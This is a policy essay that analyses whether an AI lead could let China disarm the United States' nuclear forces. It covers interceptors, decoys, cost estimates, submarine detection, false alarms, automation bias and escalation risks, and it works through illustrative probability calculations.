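Interceptors in orbit might hit a missile while its engine is still burning, before it releases its warheads and decoys. The defense would then face 20 targets from one submarine instead of 80 or more. But satellites in low orbit circle the Earth about every 90 minutes, so at any given moment most of them are too far away to reach the missiles in time.

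If each interceptor can reach any missile within 500 kilometres before the missile's engine burns out, it covers about 785,000 square kilometres, or about 1/650 of the Earth's surface. If the interceptors are spread evenly and a submarine fires 20 missiles almost together, China would need about 26,000 interceptors to have two within reach for each missile. China could reduce the number by choosing orbits that avoid the poles, but it could not concentrate the interceptors over the submarines because it would not know the submarines' locations.

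Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a space-security organization, similarly told Reuters that covering any place on Earth would take "thousands and thousands of interceptors". The American equivalent, Golden Dome, is to have hundreds or possibly thousands. The Pentagon projects a cost of about $185 billion over ten years, and the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over 20. pimpale thinks AI could make about 100,000 interceptors affordable. The United States would see China launching a network of that size, and could prepare to attack the satellites or build missiles whose engines burn out sooner.

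A smaller Chinese network would be more useful against satellites, because the targets would be fewer and follow predictable orbits. Some US officials already see the October test as a threat to satellites. That threat is more to warning and communications than to the missiles themselves, and the main American satellites for both purposes orbit much higher than Shiyan-33.

### Eighty warheads from one submarine

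Suppose China destroys every US missile submarine but one. The survivor has about 90 warheads, and after some failures it sends 80 toward China. If each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of destroying its target, firing one per warhead would let through an average of 8 warheads (80 × 0.1). With two per warhead, both would fail 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so an average of 0.8 warheads would get through. The table also shows results at 55 percent, pimpale's figure for each of the 44 interceptors that now defend the United States.

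| Interceptors per warhead | Interceptors fired | Warheads through at 90% | Warheads through at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 8 | 36 |
| 2 | 160 | 0.8 | 16 |
| 3 | 240 | 0.08 | 7 |
| 6 | 480 | almost none | 0.7 |

Even if an average of only 0.8 warheads got through, China would more likely than not suffer at least one nuclear explosion, since the chance that all 80 fail to get through is 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45 percent. China would also need interceptors in the right places, because a ground-based interceptor can defend only a limited area and the submarine could aim most of its warheads at cities outside it.

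The calculation assumes that each interceptor fails independently, which is unlikely. They share radars, software and a design, and a fault in any of these could make them all miss. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the whole system fails, and that otherwise each interceptor works about 95 percent of the time. Each still has a 90 percent chance of success overall, but the average number of warheads that get past two interceptors rises from 0.8 to about 4, and a third interceptor hardly helps. Nuclear explosions can also disrupt radio and radar, so the first warheads to explode could make later ones harder to stop.

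The calculation also assumes that China can recognize decoys. Space has no air to slow a light balloon down, so it follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The attacker can also put the warhead inside a balloon so it looks like the empty ones. Once the objects fall into the atmosphere, the air slows the empty balloons much more than the warheads, but by then there is very little time to intercept the warheads.

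If ten convincing decoys accompanied each warhead, China would face 880 objects. With 160 interceptors, two for each target, it could attack 80 of them. Only about seven of those would be warheads, so about 73 warheads would get through. To attack every object twice, China would need 1,760 interceptors. The United States keeps secret what decoys its submarine missiles carry, but the missiles have some spare capacity, because each can hold eight warheads and carries an average of between four and five.

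AI may help a missile defence system tell a warhead from a decoy by small differences, such as how quickly each cools or how it wobbles. The US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with this. But if the decoys are good enough, the sensors may not record any useful difference. China would also have to train its system without having seen the best American decoys in use. According to Liu, an expert thought that China still needed repeated tests before it could hit targets with multiple warheads.

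American defences face the same problems against Chinese missiles. With 44 interceptors, the United States could fire four at each of 11 warheads, and would probably stop ten or all of them if there were no decoys. That might have been enough against the two or three missiles that could have survived a US strike on China's old silos. But about 40 missiles might survive a strike on the new silos, and if each carried one warhead, about 30 warheads would get through.

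## Whether a large Chinese AI lead could overcome US deterrence

As of December 2026, the best AI models are American, so the argument that AI could free China from the threat of US retaliation depends on China overtaking the United States. The gap is small enough for that to be possible. An AI lead, unlike better sonar or a larger missile force, might help China with every part of a disarming strike at once.

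### How far China is from a lead

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best Chinese model that anyone can download with publicly available American models. On 3 December, that Chinese model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and an American model had first matched its score 93 days earlier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses a different index and finds that Chinese models have trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In May, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, about eight months behind.

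The gap also varies with the skill. In October, before Anthropic released its current best model, only one American model beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on another widely used index (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). China looked much weaker in hacking, which matters more for an attack on US command networks. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that the previous Kimi model scored 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top US models. CAISI cautioned that its estimate for Kimi came from a single test with 41 tasks. Companies in both countries may also have private models that are better than their released ones.

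Pimpale thinks the positions could easily reverse. If powerful AI takes a long time to arrive, China's greater industrial capacity will help it build chips and power data centres. A lead might also grow once AI does much of the work of improving AI. Pimpale suspects that the laboratories are close in capability today partly because researchers change jobs and take secrets with them, which governments could stop.

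China would need a lead of years rather than months. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to build a disarming capability. Suppose China needed three years and led by seven months, which has been the average US lead since 2023. Seven months into the project, the United States would have AI as good as China's was at the start, and 29 months to use it before China finished. The United States would still be behind, but it could make decoys or change patrol routes without the world's best AI.

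### The argument from cheaper engineering

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that deterrence has lasted because overcoming it costs too much. An attacker has to prevent launch on warning, destroy the submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and intercept the missiles that survive. Its leaders must also overcome the "nuclear taboo", the moral and political revulsion against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks none of these military tasks is physically impossible, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. The leading country could then afford sensors, weapons and defences together, while its rival still paid the old prices. China would not need to destroy mobile launchers in an attack on the United States, which keeps its land-based nuclear missiles in silos.

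The argument depends on the *cost-exchange ratio*, which is what one side must spend to cancel out each dollar the other spends. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the attacker has the advantage. The defender would have a large advantage if an interceptor cost $100,000, but that would be a hundredfold reduction. The tenfold reduction that Pimpale forecasts would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. China would then break even only if it needed one interceptor per missile. An American submarine missile carries between four and five warheads on average, so at two interceptors per warhead China would need eight to ten per missile, and more with decoys, unless it hit the missile before it released its warheads and decoys.

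Pimpale supports the forecast with the financial accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales 21 to 22 percent. Most of this spending pays for thinking and paperwork, which AI might do. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes to producing and launching the rockets. If AI eliminated all the other spending, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold reduction, AI would also have to cut production and launch costs, which include materials and technicians' wages, by roughly 70 to 80 percent.

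Some of those costs would fall too. Pimpale gives the example of a star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing. It can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand, because the maker spreads development and testing costs over few sales. But a country that bought star trackers for thousands of satellites would lower those costs per tracker even without AI. Pimpale expects larger savings on military products, which need more documentation and staff with security clearances.

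A tenfold cost reduction therefore looks optimistic, though even a threefold reduction would change what China could afford. The assumption that American costs would stay the same is harder to accept, because a United States that trailed China by a year would presumably get most of the same savings a year later.

### The argument from faster science

AI might also change what sensors can do. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper on OpenAI's website, presents a hypothetical in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. The 2030s would then bring as much progress as a century at the old rate. Before the last of the 12 planned Columbia-class submarines had made its first patrol, detection technology would be 50 years ahead of what planners had expected at the end of that boat's life.

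Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration and don't predict dates. However, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper that Pruet also worked on lists several precedents for jumps of this size (Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*). One AI weather model runs 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations, a gain that faster computers alone would not have delivered until 2045. At the rate of progress between 1994 and 2016, biologists would not have predicted protein structures as accurately as the AI system AlphaFold did until the 2070s.

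In both cases researchers had plenty of data and could check their answers. Chinese engineers have few recordings they know to be of American missile submarines, and they cannot ask the US Navy whether a faint signal came from one. They could make faster progress on the parts of the problem they can test in a laboratory. Pruet and colleagues report that AI is starting to show promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors easier to deploy. Nobody had confirmed a breakthrough when they wrote.

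A submarine's magnetic field fades so quickly with distance that even a century of progress in magnetic detectors might extend their range less than one would expect. If their sensitivity doubled every ten years, a rate assumed for illustration, they would be about 1,000 times more sensitive after a century, but their range would grow only tenfold, to about 12 kilometres at best. To make the oceans transparent, AI would probably have to find some effect of a submarine that travels much further and that nobody now measures. That is possible, but faster research does not guarantee that such an effect exists.

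Experts also disagree about whether AI will speed up science, and by how much. Pruet and colleagues quote the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that AI could slow a field down by getting good predictions out of wrong theories. Pruet and colleagues contrast this warning with Microsoft's goal of fitting 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25, and think the case for a large acceleration is getting stronger as results come in.

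### What China would have to build

Most of Pimpale's examples of work already under way are American: a network of radar satellites due to start launching in 2028, the Golden Dome missile defence, and research on underwater drones. China has begun some similar work, but on a far smaller scale than a disarming strike would require.

| Task | What China would need | What it has in 2026 | Could it hide the effort? |
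|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy silos and bases | About 1,000 accurate warheads on missiles | About 620 warheads, nearly all in storage | Not easily, once it moved them to missiles |
| Sink submarines at sea | Contact with eight to ten boats in two oceans | A sensor network still at the prototype stage | Software yes, a large drone fleet no |
| Block launch orders | Control of every route to the submarines | Unknown | Probably, until someone found the intrusion |
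| Intercept survivors | Perhaps 26,000 interceptors in orbit | One publicly known test of an orbital interceptor | No |

AI would speed up some of this work much more than the rest. Pimpale acknowledges that a project eventually has to wait for experiments, however capable the AI is. If a ten-year project involves six years of design, software and paperwork and four years of building and testing, it would still take four years even if AI did the first six years' work overnight.

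Building and testing can take a long time. Generous and colleagues note that the first Columbia submarine began construction in 2020 and is not due to be finished until 2031, and that even a modest change to a US warhead typically takes a decade. China often moves faster, as it did with its desert silos, but it was still testing its ground-based missile defences more than a decade after their first announced success.

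Putting the interceptors in orbit would be a huge industrial project. China launched about 200 satellites a year in the two years before 2024. At that rate, it would need 130 years to launch 26,000 interceptors. To finish in five years, it would have to launch 5,200 a year, 26 times its earlier rate, each with a working weapon.

The United States would notice if China began building the systems needed to overcome its deterrent. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that rivals would see a country filling the ocean with sensors or building a huge missile defence, and would probably have time to respond. Pimpale suggests that a country could disguise orbital nuclear weapons as something harmless, such as a data centre in space. But that would work only if no spy found out, and the weapons would need tests, which could reveal them. China tried to disguise its October test of an orbital interceptor,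 but the US military recognised what it was.

Pimpale thinks a disarming strike would be easiest in peacetime, without warning, when the bombers are on the ground and several submarines are in port. China is badly placed to carry out such a strike while it keeps its warheads in storage, because moving them could reveal the plan.

### How fast the United States could respond

If China's lead grew quickly, new American submarines would arrive too late, so the United States would have to start with what it has. It could send more of its existing submarines to sea, load warheads from storage onto their missiles, and use more decoys and escorts. Many of these steps need no advanced AI.

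Generous and colleagues doubt that the United States could protect its present forces against every weakness AI might find. They would rather prepare many different ways to retaliate, including weapons the country has developed but never deployed. They conclude that continued innovation could "likely always" preserve its ability to inflict unacceptable damage in response, though such innovation might start a destabilizing arms race. Winter-Levy mentions nuclear weapons carried by underwater drones or hidden in the enemy's territory before a war. Missile defences would not stop either. Such weapons would bring serious dangers of their own, so a government would want a very good reason to build them.

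*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an online forum, argues that even a large American AI lead would probably not be enough to overcome China's deterrent, because China could use its own AI industry to improve it. A deterrent that works for now gives a country time to build a better one, which gives it more time. According to the essay, Russia would probably fare worse because it has almost no AI industry. By the same reasoning, a lagging United States would be in a stronger position than a lagging China, since it has six times as many warheads and an AI industry that leads the world today.

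Pimpale is less confident about the defender. If AI makes everything cheaper for China, each new American silo or submarine could cost more than the Chinese weapons needed to defeat it. China could also respond to each US countermeasure faster than the United States could develop another. A treaty might stop the race, but the leading country would have little reason to sign one. The United States might then be tempted to sabotage China's AI, which would carry a serious risk of war.

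China would also have to consider America's allies. Britain and France each keep at least one missile submarine at sea, and a Chinese attack on the United States would trigger NATO's mutual defence commitment. Pimpale thinks it is very unclear whether the two countries would fire at China. Chinese planners would have to sink the British and French submarines as well or bet that neither country would fire.

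### How the tasks combine

The more of these things China could do, the less effective each would have to be. On an ordinary day, the United States has about 1,120 warheads on silo missiles and submarines at sea. If China relied on its strike alone, it would have to destroy 99.9 percent of them to leave an average of about one. If it also had equally effective missile defences, the strike and the defences would each have to stop 97 percent of the warheads they faced to get the same result. If it could also block launch orders, each of the three would have to stop about 90 percent.

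*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* relies on this effect when it suggests that a partial strike and a partial defence might succeed together. Progress on one task can also make another easier. Winter-Levy notes that a cyberattack that only delayed retaliation might give an attacker more time to find the remaining submarines.

But 90 percent is far beyond what China can do against submarines at sea. A launch order might also be blocked for only a few hours, after which the surviving submarines could fire. Even if an average of only one warhead got through, the chance of at least one nuclear explosion in China would be about 63 percent, assuming the warheads succeeded or failed independently.

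The tasks would probably not succeed or fail independently, because the same AI would help with all of them. Pruet and colleagues observe that AI models tend to improve at many skills together, so the country that first passes one important threshold may be the first to pass several. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that China's AI is good enough to give each of four tasks a 95 percent chance of success, and that otherwise each has a 30 percent chance. Each task then has a 62.5 percent chance overall, and multiplying the four chances as if they were independent gives 15 percent. Accounting for their shared dependence on the AI raises the chance that all four succeed to about 41 percent.

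Multiplying four separate probabilities may therefore underestimate the danger. But the tasks have different limits. Finding submarines depends on how far signals travel through water, and interceptors in orbit depend on factories and rockets, so better AI would not remove both limits at once. Even if China's AI were as good as the example allows, all four tasks would succeed only 81 percent of the time, leaving China almost a one in five chance of failing after it had started a nuclear war.

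### Why a leader would still have doubts

Lalwani asked listeners to imagine telling the US president that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with 100 percent certainty. The president would have to decide whether to believe it and risk the country on it. Xi Jinping or his successor would face the same decision. The system's result could be certain only if it had detected every decoy and trick, including any that the other side had designed with AI. Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that leaders would probably not attempt a disarming strike, largely because nobody can test one in advance.

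China would have to run about 229 realistic trials in a row without a failure to be 95 percent confident that it had the 98.7 percent success rate it would need against each submarine. It could practise on its own submarines, but they are louder than American ones and would not use American tactics. Simulations could add thousands of trials, but any mistakes in their design would affect all of them.

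History gives some reason to expect caution. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years but never used it to disarm the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to moral and political limits, since American leaders did not want to start another war and doubted the public would accept one.

Those limits might be weaker for China. Pimpale thinks authoritarian governments, and countries already at war, may be willing to accept greater losses. Pimpale also estimates that smaller, more accurate warheads could reduce deaths in a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands, which would make such a strike easier to order. But a Chinese leader would be most likely to risk one in a war that was going badly, and by then the United States would have more submarines at sea and its bombers ready to disperse.

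### If AI improved very quickly

Winter-Levy and Lalwani make an exception for a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. Lalwani said that this "could really change the calculus". They argue that the danger depends on whether one country can turn AI progress into a military advantage faster than its rivals can adapt. If it can, the rivals' forces may be exposed for a time.

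The most dangerous case might be a sudden improvement in software. An AI system that got much more out of data a country already collected would need no new satellites or drones, so rivals might not notice the change. China would gain much less from this against missile submarines than the United States would, because China's sensors are mostly in its near seas. A Chinese breakthrough might expose American attack submarines near Taiwan, while an American one could expose China's louder missile submarines and its missile trucks, which the United States already watches.

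Even after a fast takeoff, an attacker would have to build weapons, train crews and change its war plans. Winter-Levy expects this to take governments much longer than it takes the AI to improve. Some of the problems may also be too hard for any computer, as the RAND researcher Edward Geist has argued, although Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. Winter-Levy and Lalwani say governments should take a fast takeoff seriously even if they think it unlikely. They also recommend that AI and nuclear specialists, who seldom talk to each other, start doing so.

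### What a partial advantage would buy

Even if AI could never let China disarm the United States, Washington might be more likely to give way in a crisis if AI let China destroy half of the American force or intercept some of its missiles.

The political scientist Robert Jervis thought this kind of superiority mattered very little. In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), he argued that once each side can destroy the other whatever happens, a crisis depends mainly on which side is more willing to take risks. Matthew Kroenig agrees that crises are contests in risk-taking, but argues that a country that would suffer less in a nuclear war can take greater risks. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), he examined 20 crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with more warheads was more likely to get what it wanted.

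Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached a very different result in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, published the same year. They studied more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to force another country to do something, such as give up territory, and found that threats from nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than those from other states. They explain that nuclear weapons are good for defending what a country has but poor for taking what it wants, because few people believe a government would accept the consequences of using them for a limited gain.

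Kroenig's study looked at which side came out ahead in crises between nuclear powers, including those in which the winner only wanted to keep what it had, while Sechser and Fuhrmann's looked at demands for change, many of them against countries without nuclear weapons. Kroenig's result is hard to interpret because the side with more warheads often had other advantages. In the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, the United States had many more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, but also much stronger conventional forces around Cuba. President Kennedy still secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Twenty years later, several of his former advisers wrote that nuclear superiority had not been a critical factor.

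A simple model helps show what Jervis and Kroenig disagree about. Suppose a government will accept a risk of nuclear war up to the value of what is at stake divided by what it would lose in the war. Suppose also that each country would lose 100 in a nuclear war, and that Taiwan is worth 5 to China and 7 to the United States. China will then accept a 5 percent risk and the United States 7 percent, so China backs down. If AI let China halve its losses, China would accept a 10 percent risk, and the United States would back down instead. But if Taiwan were worth only 2 to the United States, China would prevail without help from AI.

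Jervis would object to the idea that China could halve its losses. If China sank four of the eight American submarines at sea, the other four would still have about 360 warheads. If it sank seven, the last would have about 90, enough to hit 90 Chinese cities. Unless it also had very good missile defences, China would hardly reduce its losses until it could destroy nearly the whole US arsenal. Kroenig's argument works better for small arsenals, where destroying half of the weapons might save half of the cities.

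### Taiwan

Sechser and Fuhrmann found that nuclear threats meant to force concessions do not work well, and a threat to make Taiwan surrender would be of this kind. Carrying it out would devastate the island China wanted to rule. China is more likely to attack or blockade Taiwan with conventional forces and use its nuclear weapons to warn the United States to stay out. That is closer to deterrence, so the poor record of nuclear blackmail is less reassuring here.

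But China can make that warning without an AI lead or nuclear superiority. It only needs to be sure it could retaliate against American cities, and the new silos already help with that. A partial ability to destroy US nuclear forces would strengthen China's position if it made Chinese leaders less afraid of American escalation, or made a US president doubt that American threats were still believable. The effect would be hard to predict, since leaders in Washington and Beijing might have very different ideas of how well the Chinese systems worked. China also could not frighten Washington with a capability it kept secret, and if it revealed the capability, the US Navy would start looking for ways to defeat it.

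An AI lead would probably help China more in a conventional war over Taiwan than against US missile submarines. Better sensors, drones and planning could make it much harder for American ships and attack submarines to reach Taiwan. If the United States could not win without using nuclear weapons first, its president would have to choose between accepting defeat and risking a nuclear attack on American cities. Many presidents would accept defeat, so China could win without threatening the missile submarines.

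*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how a leading country might go further by making a series of limited demands, each too small to be worth a nuclear war, backed by conventional superiority and AI-written propaganda. Its example is an American campaign for Taiwan's independence, but China could use the same approach in reverse. This approach may not get far on matters that a nuclear power considers vital. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's and still cannot make it do much against its will. With each new demand, China would have to guess how much more Washington would tolerate before considering the use of nuclear weapons, and a wrong guess could start a nuclear war.

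## How the buildup and AI sensing raise the risk of nuclear escalation

Nuclear war between the United States and China could begin even if neither government thought it could win. *Inadvertent escalation* occurs when one side's actions lead the other to use nuclear weapons, a result the first side neither intended nor expected. This can happen if leaders merely believe that their weapons are in danger, even if American submarines would in fact stay hidden for decades and enough Chinese missiles would survive any attack to retaliate.

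Saalman describes a 2018 report in which Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University argued that AI can be destabilizing if it makes a country's ability to retaliate look less certain, even without destroying that ability. They wrote that American work on tracking mobile missiles had already increased Chinese and Russian fears. Leaders with such fears, they argued, would feel more pressure to strike first and might also build more dangerous weapons or deploy AI before it was safe.

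Reassurance is difficult because navies and intelligence agencies keep their sensors secret. The US Navy would have to reveal how well its sonar works to prove to China that it could not find a Chinese missile submarine. Chinese leaders also have to plan well ahead, since a submarine they order today may need to hide from the sensors of the 2050s.

### Launch on warning and false alarms

China seems to want the option to launch on warning, although it still stores nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles. Suppose it armed some of its silos during a crisis over Taiwan, then received a satellite warning of missiles heading for those silos. Officers would check the warning against ground radar and pass it to the Central Military Commission. Xi and his commanders would have at most about 25 minutes to respond. Until the launch, contrary data from a second sensor, a sceptical officer or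 Xi himself could stop the process.

In September 1983, the Soviet Union's warning satellites signaled an American attack. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the system. That is hard to know, because his superiors could still have waited for radar confirmation.

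US warning computers have failed too. In November 1979 a training scenario appeared on live screens as a large Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty chip produced false counts of incoming missiles. Both times, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. In January 1995 Russian radar crews thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile, and the alert reached President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Norway had notified Moscow before the launch, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

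An alarm is more convincing when people already expect an attack. Suppose a sensor gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000 and detects 99 percent of real attacks. Suppose also that the chance of an attack is one in 10 million on a calm day and one in 1,000 on a day in a severe crisis. The table shows the chance that an alarm is real in each case. All these figures are invented.

| | One sensor raises the alarm | Two independent sensors raise the alarm |
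|---|---|---|
| Calm day | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 11 |
| Severe crisis | 1 in 2 | 999 in 1,000 |

The alarms between 1979 and 1995 all came when the two countries were not fighting each other, so officers had good reason to doubt them. The same alarm during a battle around Taiwan would be much harder to dismiss. A second sensor would show whether most alarms were real, but only if it did not share a fault with the first. Software that merged satellite and radar data into a single estimate could introduce a shared fault. Horowitz points out that AI warning software would also have to learn from simulated attacks, because there are hardly any real ones. However, software that recognised a launch a minute or two sooner would give leaders more time to think.

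The United States and Russia have had the option to launch on warning for decades, and it has not led to nuclear war. That record makes a very high risk unlikely. If the chance of an accidental war had been 5 percent a year, the two countries would have had only an 8 percent chance of getting through 50 years without one. At 1 percent a year they would have had a 61 percent chance, so the record is compatible with a risk of that size. A 1 percent annual risk would mean a 39 percent chance of accidental war over the next 50 years. Chinese officers have had less time to learn the faults of their warning system, which is new.

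### The pressure to fire first

Leaders who expect an attack may want to fire before they lose their weapons, and better sensors could increase this pressure. Suppose a government would lose 100 if the enemy struck first but only 80 if it struck first, because its attack would destroy some of the enemy's missiles. If it waits and no attack comes, it loses nothing. Striking first then makes sense only if it thinks an enemy attack is more than 80 percent likely. If better sensors cut its losses after striking first to 40, the threshold would fall to 40 percent. The enemy would know this and might become more inclined to strike first too.

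China could hardly reduce its losses by striking first, because about 720 American warheads would still be at sea. The United States could reduce its losses more, since under the earlier assumptions, and if every silo were full, a first strike would leave it facing about 40 Chinese silo missiles instead of 368. Forty nuclear explosions would still be a catastrophe, so few presidents would be tempted. But Chinese leaders cannot be sure of that, particularly if they think the United States can track their missile trucks.

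In a crisis, China would probably start by fitting warheads to missiles and sending the trucks that carry them out of their garrisons. American officials would probably notice, and would have to judge whether China was protecting its forces or preparing to attack. If the US president then dispersed American bombers and sent more submarines to sea, Chinese leaders might think an attack was coming.

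Either government could interrupt this sequence by explaining its moves or by waiting, since both would still have weapons after an attack. Waiting is easier for the United States, because it has its submarines, than for China, which would have to trust that enough of its silos, trucks and tunnels would survive.

### When a conventional war threatens nuclear forces

A war over Taiwan could endanger Chinese nuclear forces even if the United States did not intend to attack them. US submarines hunting Chinese attack submarines might have to enter the defended seas where China keeps its ballistic missile submarines.

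An American crew might mistake a Chinese missile submarine for an attack submarine. China has six missile submarines and perhaps ten nuclear-powered attack submarines. If all were equally likely to be at sea and the US Navy identified them correctly 90 percent of the time, about 6 percent of the boats it took for attack submarines would really carry nuclear missiles. If it sank five of those boats, there would be a 28 percent chance that at least one was a missile submarine. If AI sensing raised the accuracy to 99 percent, that chance would fall to about 3 percent.

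Chinese leaders would not know it was a mistake. They might learn only that a missile submarine had failed to report, and conclude that the United States had begun destroying their nuclear forces. American statements give them some reason to suspect this. In the 1980s, US strategy openly called for attacking Soviet missile submarines. Washington has not emphasised such threats in its recent public strategy, but Stefanick notes that in 2018 the head of US Pacific Command told Congress that an armed Chinese missile submarine "must be countered".

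The Cuban missile crisis nearly led to this kind of accident. In October 1962, US Navy crews dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing until another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

Strikes on land targets could have similar effects. China's DF-26 missile can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so an American strike on launchers threatening Guam might destroy some assigned nuclear missions. Saalman cites research suggesting that the regional headquarters that would direct a conventional war also collect and analyse data from China's warning sensors. A US strike on one of these headquarters could leave Chinese leaders less able to tell whether a nuclear attack was coming.

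*Averting AI Armageddon*, a 2025 study by the Washington think tank CNAS, calls this overlap "entanglement". It recommends making US cyber and space systems more resilient so that an enemy would gain less by attacking them. This would help with the American side of the problem, since the United States also uses some of its satellites for both nuclear and conventional operations.

AI may also speed up conventional wars. Horowitz thinks leaders who fear losing a war before they can make a considered decision might adopt launch on warning, or authorise commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. He adds that nuclear war plans already account for rapid conventional defeat, so greater speed need not undermine deterrence. A president could lower the risk by putting some targets off limits, but US forces would then have to leave alone some of the Chinese weapons in the battle.

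### AI advice and automatic launch

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments have found it fairly easy to reject letting an algorithm launch nuclear weapons by itself. A more likely danger is that a person would act on a computer's bad advice. For example, a program might combine satellite images and intercepted messages and report an 85 percent chance that China was about to fire. An officer short of time might pass that number to the president without the doubts behind it. Someone could still catch the error by asking what evidence the program had used, or by having a second team check the evidence without the program.

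People often fail to make such checks. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored instruments. Some people had a very reliable but imperfect automated aid, and those without it did better. People with the aid missed events it failed to point out, and followed its wrong advice even when fully accurate instruments contradicted it. This tendency, called automation bias, contributed to US Patriot missile crews shooting down friendly aircraft in 2003.

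Horowitz expects the danger to be greatest when a technology is new and people trust it too much. After some failures, they may trust it too little and disregard good software that correctly identifies an alarm as false. With experience, their trust should come closer to matching the system's reliability. But nuclear crises are rare, so officers will get little experience using AI in real ones.

Some leaders might automate a launch on purpose. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, in case an attack killed its leaders. By most accounts, if the system detected signs of nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, it gave officers in a bunker the authority to launch. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, suggest that fear of a rival's AI could lead more countries to build such systems, or to let more people order a launch.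 Either step would make retaliation harder to prevent but substantially raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

Automation might also make threats more believable. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) surveyed British members of parliament and two samples of the public about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia warned NATO not to help Estonia. All three surveys gave some, though inconsistent, evidence that a nuclear threat worked better when a machine would carry it out. Among the public, automated threats also increased support for military spending compared with vaguer threats, so a government that made them might face a better-armed opponent later.

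### Does confidence make countries more careful with AI?

Horowitz argues that countries confident in their second-strike capability are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways. They gain little from a launch system that is faster but less reliable, because they could still retaliate after an attack. A country that fears losing its nuclear weapons within minutes might accept the risk of using such a system. He expects North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to be more tempted than the United States, and suggests that Russia is interested in nuclear-armed drones partly because its conventional forces are weaker than America's.

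The United States fits the argument because its submarines give it the most secure second strike of any country, and its 2022 nuclear policy promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. But the American military is also cautious about AI because its rules require strict testing, so confidence in its second strike may not be the main reason for that promise.

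For most of its nuclear history, China had little assurance that its missiles would survive an attack, which should have made automation attractive. Instead it kept its warheads in storage and planned to retaliate later. In November 2024, when its new silos were built but perhaps still mostly empty, Xi also affirmed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. China's leaders seem to have been influenced more by the wish to keep political control of the weapons than by doubts about their survival.

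China is improving its ability to launch on warning, even though the silos should be making it more confident and therefore more careful. Horowitz notes that authoritarian leaders may prefer machines to soldiers they distrust, and Xi has purged much of the Rocket Force. That distrust could push him toward automation, or make him unwilling to hand control to any person or machine.

If AI made the United States much better at tracking China's missile trucks, China might feel less secure than before, even with more missiles. Horowitz's argument plausibly describes a general tendency, but it is not enough to predict what China will do.

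### Arms racing

An arms race usually develops over years, through budgets and construction. American missile defences and tracking satellites give China a reason to build more silos, and the silos give American planners a reason to load more warheads. Each side bases its decisions partly on forecasts of what the other may be able to do in 10 or 20 years. Chen and Zhu feared that such a race would push countries into fielding unsafe AI.

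Officials have more time to stop this process than they would have in a crisis. They can also choose weapons that protect their own forces without threatening the other side's. Quieter American submarines do not endanger China's silos, but a network for tracking missile trucks makes China less secure even if the United States never intends to strike first. Perry World House finds that nuclear-armed countries are mostly investing in deterrence rather than cooperation. France, for example, announced in March 2026 that it would enlarge its arsenal.

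### Attacks on AI programmes

If leaders thought a rival's AI would soon expose their nuclear forces, they might try to stop it first. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will sabotage a rival that seems close to dominance in AI, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. They think the threat of sabotage could deter dangerous AI projects, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear attack.

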